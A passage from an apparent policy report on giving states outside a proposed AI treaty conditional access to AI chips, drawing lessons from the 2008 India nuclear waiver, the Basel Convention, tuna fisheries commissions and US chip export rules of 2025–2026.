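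Smuggling of that kind is profitable whenever one group of buyers can get a product more easily than another. If compliant outsiders could buy only 80 percent of the chips they wanted, companies in member states could profit by reselling chips to them. Partial access might therefore require stricter checks on resale within member states than full access would.

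## When powerful states get access and stay outside

The outsiders that sought exemptions under the Montreal Protocol were mostly small buyers, and on paper they had to accept nearly every duty of membership. Large states can get better terms. Since 2008, India has been able to buy reactors and uranium from abroad while keeping its nuclear weapons and staying outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The United States signed the Basel Convention on hazardous waste without ratifying it, and has kept trading waste with some of the convention's members.

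### The rule that shut India out

The NPT lets the five countries that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, but they must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members give up nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, they expect help with civil nuclear power. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons.

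India made the plutonium for that test in a reactor that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common guidelines for nuclear exports. *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy* (Hibbs 2016) describes how American officials in 1974 faced much the same choice that AI negotiators would face over chips. They considered refusing new cooperation agreements to countries outside the NPT, to give those countries a reason to join, but worried that favouring members would hinder safeguarded trade with countries that stayed out.

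In 1992 the suppliers made "full-scope safeguards" a condition of sale. A country without recognised nuclear-weapon status could buy reactors, fuel and related equipment only if it accepted inspections of all its nuclear activities. This was a conduct rule, because a country could accept the inspections without joining the treaty. But India could not have kept a weapons programme under those inspections, so complying from outside would have required it to give up almost as much as joining.

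The restrictions hurt India but did not bring it into the NPT. Its near-exclusion from nuclear trade lasted 34 years and held back its civil nuclear industry, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*. India still had some foreign suppliers. *The U.S.-Indian Deal and Its Impact* (Squassoni) reports that France fuelled India's American-built Tarapur reactors until 1992 and China did so from 1994 to 2004. Argentina and Brazil joined the NPT in the years after the 1992 rule, but the rule may have had little to do with it. *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal* (Perkovich, 2010) attributes their decisions to broader plans to integrate with the global nuclear order.

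### What India promised and what it kept

In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan to resume civil nuclear trade. The plan required an exemption from the full-scope rule, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted on 6 September 2008. The group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists India's commitments. This table shows them alongside what India kept.

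| India accepted | India did not accept |
|---|---|
| Inspections of 14 existing power reactors and any future ones it declares civilian | Inspections of eight other power reactors or of military sites |
| The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers, at civilian sites | The protocol at any other site |
| Continuing its voluntary halt to nuclear tests | A legally binding test ban |
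| Support for negotiating a treaty to end production of bomb material | A halt to its own production |
| Export controls that match the suppliers' guidelines | Membership of the NPT or its duty to pursue disarmament |

If India tests again, the suppliers will consult one another, but they have not agreed to stop selling. American law is stricter and calls for an end to American nuclear exports to India after a test.

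The waiver required inspection only of the nuclear facilities India called civilian, rather than all its nuclear facilities. Perkovich points out that foreign fuel for the inspected reactors allows India to use more of its own scarce uranium to make plutonium in the uninspected ones.

The same thing could happen with chips. Suppose a country has 30,000 H100s running software for banks and hospitals. It buys another 50,000 under inspection and moves the software onto them, which frees the original 30,000 uninspected chips for other uses. At the speeds used earlier, those chips could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling for a training run, 10²⁴ operations, in less than ten hours. Making the buyer declare every large cluster, the remedy described earlier, would prevent this if inspectors could visit them all. That condition would be equivalent to full-scope safeguards, which the nuclear suppliers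 dropped for India because the country mattered enough to them.

### How India got its terms

The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so any of its 45 members could have blocked the waiver, and several wanted to. *India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) Membership* (Bano 2013) lists Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland among the countries that sought tougher conditions. Their proposals included regular reviews of India's compliance and an end to the waiver if India tested a weapon.

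India wanted what it called a "clean and unconditional" exemption. The first American draft, in 2006, said suppliers would keep striving for full-scope safeguards. The next draft dropped this after India objected. At a meeting in August 2008, other members proposed more than 50 amendments. The final text contained about a dozen changes, which Squassoni (2008), in *Missed Opportunity*, calls superficial.

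Diplomats and parliamentarians from smaller supplier countries told Perkovich they gave in because their leaders and companies feared political and economic penalties from the United States, France, Russia and India. They said they would readily have stood with an influential country such as Germany if it had held out for better terms. But Germany supported the deal, largely because it didn't want India to disfavour German companies when awarding state contracts.

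A veto may be of little use to a small supplier. Suppose, for example, that tougher terms are worth 3 to each supplier country, and the buyer can punish those that block a deal by withholding contracts worth 12 in total. A country that blocks the deal alone gains 3 and loses 12. If five countries block it together and split the punishment, each gains 3 and loses 2.4, so blocking is worthwhile. Even then, each of the five would rather let the other four block the deal.

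The order of events also favoured India. The United States and India settled the basic terms before they consulted the other suppliers. Perkovich thinks the others would probably have pushed for stronger terms if the United States had approached them at the beginning.

### Fuel, reactors and warheads since 2008

India quickly found sellers of uranium. In February 2009 it agreed to buy 2,000 tonnes from Russia. Australia, which has about 28 percent of the world's uranium, took much longer. It signed an agreement with India in 2014, but the two governments completed the final arrangements only in July 2026, as Dutta (2026) reports in *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*.

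India built reactors more slowly than it had planned. Foreign companies disliked a 2010 Indian law that could make them pay part of the damages after an accident. Ghoshroy (2016), in *Taking stock*, found that American companies had sold India no reactors. India then had 4.8 gigawatts of nuclear capacity and a target of 20 gigawatts by 2020. By October 2026 it had 24 operable reactors, with a total capacity of about 8.8 gigawatts, and was building eight more, according to the World Nuclear Association's *India*. The Express Tribune reported in *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026) that the government also planned to open the industry to private and foreign investors.

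India has largely done what it promised. Its Additional Protocol took effect in July 2014, though Hibbs calls it extremely limited in scope. India has also kept to its halt on testing, but that halt began ten years before the waiver.

Meanwhile, India's arsenal has grown. Ghoshroy cites estimates of 110 to 120 warheads in 2016. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the total at 190 in 2026 and judged that India had deployed 12 of them, its first known deployment, according to The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026). The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates in *Countries* that India also has 9.9 tonnes of plutonium, give or take 5.3 tonnes, separated from the fuel of uninspected power reactors, and about 0.4 tonnes from inspected ones. The panel doesn't count the 9.9 tonnes as directly available for weapons.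 India might have built the same warheads without the waiver, so we can't tell from these figures how much imported fuel helped.

India is still outside the NPT, along with Pakistan, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. It has been trying to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016, and in June 2026 it was still collecting statements of support, including one from Slovakia. *India's Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* (Parekh, 2026) lists China, Austria, Ireland and Switzerland among the opponents, who object that India has not joined the NPT. China also argues that the group should consider Pakistan's application alongside India's.

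Parekh favours admitting India but acknowledges that it already has the trading rights. Membership of the group would mainly bring status and a say in the rules. India has gone ten years without either and still has not joined the NPT, which is unsurprising because joining would require it to give up its weapons.

### How other countries responded

Pakistan said it had the same claim to nuclear trade as India. The Bush administration refused, citing the black-market network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. Israel, also outside the NPT, proposed general criteria in 2007 that would have exempted both Israel and India. The suppliers did not adopt them.

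In 2010 China planned to build two more power reactors in Pakistan, which Squassoni said would be a blatant violation of the suppliers' guidelines. China has since built both, and two larger ones near Karachi. India's 2008 waiver made it harder for other suppliers to object. But China had been supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme since long before then, so it might have built the reactors anyway.

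At the NPT's 2010 review conference, the 118 countries of the Non-Aligned Movement also complained that the deal had given an outsider more benefits than they received as members. They wanted the final document to require full-scope safeguards for both existing and new supply arrangements. The United States argued against the word "existing" because it would have covered India, and the final document mentioned only new arrangements.

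There is one reported case of a country holding back on a safeguards commitment because of the deal. An official told Perkovich that the country, which Perkovich does not name, had put off adopting the Additional Protocol because its leaders were dismayed to see India rewarded. A North Korean diplomat also cited India when demanding that his country receive a promised nuclear plant before it finished disarming. "You did it for India," he told an American who objected. But North Korea had already left the NPT and was probably looking for any argument that might help.

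### Was the waiver worth it?

Critics say the waiver rewarded India for refusing to join the treaty. Squassoni wrote in 2008 that it gave India many of the treaty's rights with none of its responsibilities. Perkovich reports that countries without nuclear weapons felt the deal devalued their restraint. They had accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities in return for access to nuclear trade, and India now had that access while it kept making bombs.

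Defenders reply that India was never going to join, so inspecting some of its reactors was better than inspecting almost none. *Why the US–India Nuclear Accord is a Good Deal* describes India's opposition to the non-proliferation regime as consistent. Ashley Tellis, an American advocate of the deal, argued that India had maintained its good record on nuclear exports entirely by choice and could change its mind, whereas an agreement with clear benefits and obligations would commit it to maintaining that record. Perkovich answers that a United Nations Security Council resolution already obliged India to keep strict export controls.

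The waiver's defenders are almost certainly right that India would not have joined. It had refused for 40 years, more than three decades of them under trade restrictions, and membership would have required it to disarm. The waiver was recruitment, in the sense used earlier, and did not lead India to choose outsider status over membership.

But the value of recruiting an outsider depends on the safeguards it accepts. India chose which reactors to open to inspection and kept enough closed to be able to expand its arsenal. Perkovich thinks the deal could have been a worthwhile advance if India had agreed to a binding test ban and stopped making bomb material. Nobody knows whether India would have accepted those terms. An Indian official said at the time that India would reserve the right to walk away if the suppliers imposed conditions, but this may have been a negotiating tactic.

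Besides safeguards, the United States wanted closer relations with India, partly to balance China. South Asian Voices' *The U.S.-India Nuclear Deal Ten Years On* says that Washington judged this worth the risk of weakening non-proliferation norms. The deal did fairly well at improving relations, but other countries bore the risk without gaining a partner.

There is much less evidence about the waiver's effect on treaty members. Perkovich's evidence comes from a single unnamed country. Hibbs wrote in 2016 that the public record offered little guidance on how countries would respond if the suppliers went further and admitted India to their group. To measure the waiver's effect, researchers could compare how quickly countries adopted the Additional Protocol before and after 2008, and check whether the countries that objected most to the waiver slowed down the most. They would also need to ask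 officials why their countries delayed.

The treaty has survived, and no country has left it since 2008. Its last three review conferences all failed to agree on a final document, but for other reasons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the 2015 failure to disputes over a proposed conference on a weapons-free zone in the Middle East, the 2022 failure to disputes over a Russian-occupied power plant in Ukraine, and the 2026 failure mainly to disputes over Iran.

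This is only mildly reassuring for an AI agreement. By 2008 nearly every country had joined the NPT, so the waiver could discourage few others from joining. A member that wanted India's terms could not easily get them, because it would have had to leave the treaty and build a bomb. A new AI agreement would have few members and many undecided governments. Any of those governments could stay outside simply by not ratifying, so generous terms for one outsider could do much more to discourage joining.

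### The United States and the Basel Convention

The Basel Convention bans trade with outsiders, but Article 11 makes an exception for trade under separate agreements with equally strict standards. The United States signed the convention in 1990, and the Senate consented to ratification in 1992. But Congress did not pass the law needed to carry it out, so the United States never ratified it.

American companies could still trade waste with many of their usual partners. The United States has bilateral agreements with Canada and Mexico, and a wider arrangement among OECD members covers waste sent for recycling or other recovery. These agreements cover particular shipments and do not require the United States to adopt the convention's rules for the rest of its waste trade.

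The Basel exception is also loosely supervised. De Anzizu notes that the CITES secretariat has some control over how members apply that convention's rules on non-parties, while the Basel Convention has no such provision. De Anzizu considers this a weakness that could let both members and non-members get around the treaty. The governments making an agreement largely judge for themselves whether its standards are high enough, and a small country may find it hard to insist on strict ones with a partner as large as the United States.

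In January 2021 the convention's members extended its trade controls to most plastic waste, except for clean, sorted plastic meant for recycling. Members could no longer accept controlled plastic waste from the United States unless a separate agreement covered it. Canada and the United States had made such an agreement in 2020, so their trade could continue. American exporters lost lawful access to many other markets, especially in developing countries.

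The separate agreements plausibly reduced the pressure on Congress to act, since a waste company that can already ship to Canada and Mexico has little reason to lobby for ratification. But there are at least two other explanations. Ratification required a new law giving the government more power over waste exports, which some companies and legislators would have opposed whatever happened to trade. The United States has also signed but not ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity, which does not ban trade with outsiders, so Congress evidently can leave a treaty unratified without an exception like Article 11.

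Countries adopted the plastic rules in 2019, so American exporters had more than a year's warning that they would lose markets. The United States still had not ratified the Basel Convention when the rules took effect in 2021, which is slight evidence against the idea that the separate agreements kept it out. The Basel case shows that a large country can manage outside a treaty for decades, but not that easier access kept it there. A better test would compare lobbying by companies that lost markets in 2021 with lobbying by companies that kept them.

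### What a large buyer does to the terms

If a government that wanted 50,000 chips refused to declare its existing clusters, sellers could turn it away without losing much revenue. If the government wanted a million chips, the sale would be worth about $31 billion at 2025 prices, and some sellers would look for a compromise. A country that can buy a million chips is also more likely to be able to build dangerous AI systems, so sellers would be under the most pressure to relax safeguards for the buyers where safeguards are most important.

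The terms can also become harder to enforce once trade has begun. Perkovich warned that India could stockpile imported fuel until it could withstand a cutoff, and that foreign companies with contracts to build reactors there would have reason to oppose sanctions. Stockpiling would work less well for chips because chips become outdated within a few years. But chip sellers that depended on a large customer would be just as reluctant to lose it.

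Concessions to one outsider can dissuade governments that were ready to join. With outsiders at 80 percent access, State 1 from the earlier example preferred joining, worth 50, to complying from outside, worth 40. Suppose State 2, a valuable customer, negotiates easier terms for itself. If State 1 then expects concessions worth 15, complying from outside is worth 55, and it no longer wants to join.

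State 1 might be wrong to expect this. Pakistan and Israel both asked for treatment like India's, and neither got a waiver. Suppliers can limit the damage by stating clearly that an exception applies to one country only. But then they are openly favouring that country, which many NPT members resented about India's deal.

Hibbs recommends general standards for admitting countries outside the NPT to the suppliers' group. Deciding case by case gives powerful countries more opportunity to apply pressure through bilateral relationships. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) proposed fourteen conditions for admitting such countries, including a promise to follow the NPT's articles on disarmament and on not spreading nuclear weapons. Chip sellers could likewise publish their terms for outsiders before any large buyer applies.

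Once suppliers have given one country access on easy terms, it is much harder to set strict terms for the next. Perkovich suggested that the suppliers write criteria for nuclear trade with Pakistan and Israel, but said these should be ones that India would have met before its deal. Anything tougher would have looked unfair to Pakistan, because the suppliers had settled for so little from India.

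## Whether temporary outsider status leads to membership

The nuclear suppliers set no end date for India's waiver, so India never had to choose between keeping its access and joining the treaty. Chip sellers could instead grant outsider status for a limited time, as a step toward membership. Several fisheries commissions offer a status like this, one of them since 1999. The status has mostly led to membership where the outsider stood to gain a share of the fish and the members were willing to let it in.

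### What a cooperating state gets

A fisheries commission is a treaty body that limits catches in one region, usually including parts of the high seas, where any country's boats may fish. Under the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, states that fish there must join the commission or apply its rules. Commissions therefore offer outsiders a formal status, usually called "cooperating non-contracting party". States with this status, or cooperators, are compliant outsiders.

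Each year the chair of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) writes to every outsider known to fish in its area, urging it to join or apply for cooperating status. Under the rules that IOTC (2026) circulated in March, an applicant must supply the same data as a member, describe its fleet, promise to respect the commission's measures and explain how it makes its ships comply. A committee checks the application, partly to keep out surplus boats from other oceans. The commission reviews the status every year and either renews it or revokes it for non-compliance. According to IOTC's *Structure of the Commission*, cooperators follow the same regulations as members and pay no dues, but they have no vote.

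The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) grants cooperating non-member status for one year at a time and decides what each cooperating non-member may do. Under the current limits, given in WCPFC's *Cooperating Non-Member Requests for 2027* (2026), El Salvador's fishing vessels may spend 29 days a year on the high seas, and Thailand may send only fuel ships and carriers, which collect other ships' catches at sea. WCPFC's *Cooperating Non-Member Requests for 2023* (2022) records that Nicaragua, which had permission for one fishing vessel, asked for a second in 2020 and 2021, but other states would not support it. Cooperating non-members pay about half of what they would owe as members. Their bills for 2026 ranged from about $19,000 for Liberia to $76,000 for Ecuador.

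Cooperating non-member status can also open markets. When Viet Nam first obtained it, VietnamPlus' *Vietnam becomes WCPFC's cooperating non-member* reported that Spain and the United States had been rejecting Vietnamese tuna and swordfish products because the country belonged to no regional fisheries body.

### Eight states in the Indian Ocean

The IOTC's *Relationship to Cooperating Non–Contracting Parties* (2015) describes cooperating non-contracting party status as "short term and transitory (though this is loosely applied)". By January 2015, the IOTC had granted the status to eight states.

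| State | Cooperator | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 2000–2004 | Member since 2004 |
| Indonesia | 2003–2007 | Member since 2007 |
| Belize | 2006 | Member from 2007, left in 2016 |
| Mozambique | 2011 | Member since 2012 |
| South Africa | 2005–2016 | Member since 2016 |
| Senegal | 2006 to at least January 2017 | Now neither |
| Djibouti | 2014 to at least January 2017 | Now neither |
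| Uruguay | 2007 | Now neither |

Five of the eight joined, four of them within about five years, and four of the five are still members. Bangladesh was a cooperator by 2015 and joined in 2018. The only current cooperators are Liberia, which has held the status since 2015, and Panama. In May 2026 the commission agreed that both could hold that status until the end of the next annual session, according to IOTC (2026).

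Belize went from outsider to member in about a year, but its membership ended on the last day of 2016 (IOTC, 2017). In its withdrawal letter, the government said it had limited capacity to carry out its obligations (IOTC, 2015). A second letter gave financial and administrative reasons (IOTC, 2015). Belize had had no ships in the area since the end of 2014, so it had little reason to stay, and it asked the commission to waive its dues for 2016.

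South Africa took the longest of the five to join. For a decade it fished in the Indian Ocean as a cooperator without paying dues. *Benefits of accessions for South Africa*, in which the South African Government made the case for joining, put the expected fee at 350,000 rand a year. In return, the country would get a vote and a stronger position in talks on dividing the catch, which the IOTC had recently begun preparing for.

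The same document recommended joining a second body, the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), where the benefit was more concrete. South Africa had a 40-tonne quota there as a cooperator and expected an automatic increase of 150 tonnes if it joined. The fisheries department later told parliament that the country's allocation would fall by 135 tonnes unless it joined by 31 March 2015, according to People's Assembly, a site that tracks the South African parliament.

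Parliament approved both treaties that September. In October 2016 the bluefin commission raised South Africa's quota from 150 to 423 tonnes (SAnews, *SA's southern Bluefin tuna allocation increased*, 2016), and Japan promised another 27. The South African Government valued the combined 450 tonnes at about 270 million rand and had expected membership to cost at most 1 million rand a year.

Parliament missed the March deadline, but the quota before the 2016 increase was still 150 tonnes, so the threatened cut either never happened or didn't last. The prospect of a larger quota probably did more than the annual reviews to bring South Africa in. According to CCSBT, South Africa exceeded its bluefin allocation in every period from 2010 to 2014, but the commission still confirmed its status.

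### States that cannot get in

In 2022 eight states asked the Pacific commission (WCPFC) to renew their status: Curaçao, Ecuador, El Salvador, Liberia, Nicaragua, Panama, Thailand and Viet Nam. None has become a member since. Six of them applied again in 2026, along with the Bahamas. Ecuador did not reapply, and the commission now lists Nicaragua as an observer.

Several of these outsider states have tried to join, but existing members must agree by consensus to invite a new one. Ecuador and El Salvador formally asked for invitations in 2016, and the members did not agree, according to an American discussion paper published by WCPFC (2017). Some members wanted "more of a level playing field" for small island states first. The United States argued that the commission should not become a "closed club".

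Viet Nam has been a cooperator since 2009 and said in 2022 that it wanted to become a member. VAN's *WCPFC discusses roadmap for Viet Nam's official accession* (2026) lists the main obstacles as members' reservations, gaps in Viet Nam's catch data and a European Union warning over illegal fishing. An adviser quoted there says that a three-quarters vote could decide Viet Nam's membership if consensus fails, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the treaty's wording on invitations.

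Members of a fisheries agreement have a reason to refuse newcomers, who may want part of a limited catch. Serdy (2011) argues in *Postmodern International Fisheries Law, or We Are All Coastal States Now* that fisheries law is increasingly about existing fishing states trying to exclude newcomers, often after helping to deplete the stock themselves. Members of an AI agreement would have less reason to exclude others, since another state's restraint makes them safer. But they might be just as protective if membership came with a share of something scarce, such as a fixed number of chips.

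Other cooperators may have little interest in joining. Six of the Pacific commission's eight current cooperators mainly provide carrier or fuel ships. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Bahamas-Flagged Reefer Ships Set to Benefit from Renewed WCPFC Cooperation* (2025) calls the country's renewed cooperator status a great benefit to its refrigerated carriers. A state that only transports other countries' fish has no catch share to negotiate, so membership would give it little beyond a vote while doubling its dues.

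The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) is easier to join. Any government that belongs to the United Nations or one of its specialised agencies can become a member by depositing the papers. ICCAT's cooperating non-members include Bolivia, Guyana and Suriname, which could join as UN members, and Taiwan, which is not a UN member and cannot join. The Pacific and bluefin commissions both found ways to seat Taiwan alongside their members, so the obstacle is how the Atlantic treaty defines membership. The drafters of a chip agreement could choose a definition that admits Taiwan, the main chip manufacturer.

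### Dues, renewal and a share of the catch

The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) requires an applicant for cooperating non-contracting party (CNCP) status to say that it intends to contribute as much in dues as it would owe as a member, under its *Rules for Cooperating Non-Contracting Parties* (2016). In 2021 the secretariat invited the three CNCPs, Curaçao, Liberia and Panama, to join or renew their status. All three asked to renew, according to SPRFMO's *Applications for CNCP Status for 2022*.

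| Commission | Renewal | Cooperator's dues | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Ocean | Continues unless revoked | None | Five of the first eight joined |
| Western and Central Pacific | Earned yearly | About half a member's | None of the eight from 2022 has joined |
| South Pacific | Earned yearly | Voluntary, at a member's level | All three chose renewal in 2021 |

Most of the Indian Ocean cooperators joined, even though they saved the most on dues by staying outside, which suggests that these savings were not what kept states out. Dues may still matter to a small administration such as Belize's, but in the South Pacific, charging cooperators the same dues as members was not enough to bring in states with nothing else to gain.

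Making states earn renewal doesn't seem to lead them to join either. The Indian Ocean rules are the most lenient on paper, but many of the same states also apply every year under the strict Pacific reviews. Reviews are better at getting outsiders to cooperate than at getting them to join. The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission turned Djibouti down in 2013 because it had not attended the meetings, and accepted it a year later. In 2022 the Pacific commission's compliance committee made Panama explain what it was doing about ships suspected of illegal fishing.

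A lasting interest in the fish better distinguishes the countries that joined from those that did not. Indonesia, Mozambique, South Africa and Bangladesh have Indian Ocean coasts, and all four joined and stayed. Senegal and Uruguay are on the Atlantic and never joined. But the Philippines has no Indian Ocean coast and is still a member, while Djibouti is in the region and let its status lapse. With so few cases, this explanation is only plausible.

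The prospect of a quota can also lead a country to delay joining. Serdy notes that South Korea put off joining the bluefin convention until it had negotiated an acceptable share. Countries also keep bargaining after they join. When the bluefin commission reached no decision on Indonesia's request for a larger share in 2025, Indonesia said it was "evaluating its participation", according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin tuna catch* (2025). In the Indian Ocean, South Africa joined partly to have a say in how the catch is divided, but members have failed to agree on this for more than 15 years.

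### What outsiders' freedom does to members

Serdy argues that outsiders' freedom to fish on the high seas gives members a reason to refuse to limit their own catch. He cites anecdotal reports that Taiwanese boats moved onto bluefin grounds after Japanese boats had filled their quota and left, so the Taiwanese boats apparently caught some of the fish Japan had given up.

Cooperating status reduces this problem because the outsider takes on the members' fishing rules, which keeps the obligation gap small. The bluefin commission, for example, requires cooperators to promise in writing every year to follow all its measures and decisions.

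An outsider that accepted only the chip conditions could still host research that members had banned, which would leave much more of the problem in place. Companies in member states would see foreign competitors doing that work and could press their governments to relax the ban.

### Why an expiry date bites slowly on chips

A fishing commission can take away an outsider's whole benefit within a year by refusing to renew its annual permit, but an outsider that is refused more chips can still use the ones it already has.

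Suppose an outsider buys 20,000 chips a year and each chip lasts five years. After five years, it holds 100,000. If its status then expires and sellers stop deliveries, it loses only the oldest 20,000 each year, so it still has 80,000 after one year and 60,000 after two. If those 60,000 were H100s, a training run on them could still reach the MIRI draft's training ceiling in under five hours.

Five years is a reasonable guess at a chip's life. In 2025 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spread the cost of most of their servers over roughly five to six years in their accounts. Critics, including the investor Michael Burry, objected that AI chips have a product cycle of only two or three years. Both figures concern how long a chip is worth running when better ones are for sale. A government that can't buy replacements may keep its chips until they fail.

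If chips last L years, a state that has bought the same number every year still has 1 − t/L of its stock t years after the cutoff. After two years, it has a third left if chips last three years, 60 percent if they last five, and 75 percent if they last eight.

The oldest chips are also the slowest, so computing power falls more slowly than the number of chips. If each year's chips are 30 percent faster than the last, the state in the example keeps 89 percent of its computing power after one year and 75 percent after two. But its computing power would have grown if it had kept buying, so after two years it has only 44 percent of what it would have had. Expiry is therefore a real threat to a government that wants to keep up with its competitors, but a weak one to a government that wants to do a single dangerous training run.

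The delay can even make it profitable to break the terms. If the invented values for State 2 are yearly amounts, a compliant outsider with full access gets 100 from its chips and loses 70 by complying, so it gains 30 a year. If it expels the inspectors, it avoids the loss of 70 but gets no more deliveries. Its remaining chips are worth 80 in the first year, then 60, 40, 20 and nothing, or 200 in total. It would have to comply for seven years to gain more than that. The calculation leaves out sanctions and the disadvantage of falling behind, so a real government would have more reason to comply, but sellers shouldn't rely on the loss of future deliveries alone to keep it compliant.

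An outsider might also follow every rule and still lose its status because it had not joined in time. If its duty to admit inspectors ended on the same day, 80,000 chips would be running without supervision a year later. The inspection duty should therefore last as long as each chip works, even if the state loses its right to buy more.

### Yearly caps, leases and rented computing

A government that expects to lose its access can stock up beforehand. If the state in the example bought 60,000 chips in its last permitted year instead of 20,000, it would have 140,000 at the cutoff and still have 100,000 two years later. A cap of 20,000 a year prevents this. It also limits a new buyer to 20,000 chips by its first review, after one year.

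Leasing shortens the delay further, because outsiders have to return the chips. In this table, the leases last two years and half of them end each year.

| Form of access | At cutoff | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought, no cap, with a final rush | 140,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Bought, capped at 20,000 a year | 100,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Leased, and returned on time | 100,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
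| Rented in members' data centres | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The leasing figures depend on the outsider returning the chips. A company can't easily repossess chips from a government that refuses, unless they need regular digital permission to keep running. Cloud access, which means renting computing power over the internet, avoids this problem because the chips never leave the member state. State 2 would then lose all access on the day it broke the terms, and would gain nothing by breaking them.

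For the same reason, some governments won't want to rent. A foreign host could switch off the computing their banks and hospitals use, and they may worry that it could read their data. If State 2 considered rented computing worth only 60 percent as much as its own chips, it would refuse the offer, because it accepts safeguards only when its access is worth more than 70 percent of a member's. Sellers might also hesitate, because cutting off a hospital's computing overnight would be a harsh response to a late inspection report. A host would probably need a way to cut off AI training while leaving essential services running.

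Caps can also encourage states to join, though slowly. Suppose sellers cut the outsider's yearly purchases from 20,000 chips to 16,000, while a member that already holds 100,000 can keep buying 20,000 a year. The outsider's stock falls to 96,000 after one year, 92,000 after two and 88,000 after three, and eventually settles at 80,000. State 1 joins when its access drops below 90 percent of a member's. If it considered only its current chips, it would wait until the third year. A government that planned ahead would join sooner if it believed sellers would keep the lower cap.

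A final deadline for joining would put more pressure on State 1, but State 2, which will never join, would abandon the safeguards once its access ended. Deadlines are better suited to governments that have signed the treaty and are waiting for their legislatures to ratify it. The Montreal parties gave members in a similar position extra time to ratify an amendment. Sellers could give a signatory a member's chip access for two years, then lower its cap if it still hadn't ratified. A state that cannot join, like Taiwan in the Atlantic, needs a status it can keep renewing, because a deadline would punish it for something it can't change.

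## How chip access was made conditional in 2025 and 2026

American export rules have already used several of these tools, including caps and larger allowances for governments that sign security arrangements. They are the closest existing example of conditional chip access. But they serve American policy, mainly by keeping advanced chips away from China, and other governments cannot join them or vote on them. They also restrict who gets chips much more than what trusted buyers do with them, so a company could probably meet every American condition and still train a model that an AI treaty would ban.

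### A cap of 50,000 chips

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule put countries into three tiers, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* compares to flying first class, flying coach and having no ticket.

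The rule counted chips by "total processing performance", roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800. This table converts the main limits into H100s.

| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Companies from the United States and 18 close partners, buying for use in those countries | No cap, and usually no licence |
| Any other country not under an American arms embargo | About 50,000 in total through 2027 |
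| The same country, if its government gives security assurances | Up to about 100,000 |
| One approved company in such a country | About 40,000 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Countries under an arms embargo, including China, and Macau | Licences normally refused |

The ordinary cap would have covered only the 50,000-chip data centre in the first example. A government could double the cap only by signing an arrangement with Washington. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these arrangements would align the country's export controls, technology security and clean energy policy with American efforts.

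This was a real reward for signing, but it would have mattered only to countries that wanted more than 50,000 chips. Even those countries had another option, because the bureau could approve individual companies that met its security requirements. An approved company's chips did not count against the country's cap, and one such company could eventually hold 320,000, while a government's signature added only 50,000 to the cap. A treaty that let companies qualify for chips on their own could similarly weaken a government's reason to join.

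Even approved companies would not have had full access, because the bureau set their limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, so nobody found out how many governments would have signed. Industry and American allies had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It remained law for another 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied. In November 2026 the government rescinded most of it but kept a provision that extends American controls to many foreign-made chips wherever they are sold.

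### Terms for individual buyers

The United States had already asked foreign governments for assurances before the Diffusion Rule. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that, under a data-centre programme that began in October 2024, a host country had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure".

After dropping the Diffusion Rule's caps, the Trump administration negotiated with buyers one at a time. In May 2025 it agreed to work with the United Arab Emirates on a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to align its security rules with American ones and to invest in data centres in the United States. That November the Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. A GB300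 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so either purchase would have exceeded the Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap for a whole country.

The Gulf states, like India in its nuclear deal, received terms written specifically for them. Those terms included investment in the United States, which does nothing to make a data centre in Abu Dhabi safer. This requirement also favours rich buyers, because a poorer country with equally good inspections could not have offered the same investment.

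A draft US rule that became public in March 2026 would have made government promises a general condition of the largest chip purchases, but the Commerce Department withdrew it within weeks.

Even Chinese companies can buy some advanced chips if certain conditions are met. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), the buyer must show that its security procedures are good enough, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The exporter must also certify that American customers have enough of the product and that making more for China will not take factory capacity away from them. A Chinese company can improve its security, but it can't do anything about a shortage in the United States, so supply conditions like these protect American customers without giving the buyer any extra reason to behave well.

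### The licences of November 2026

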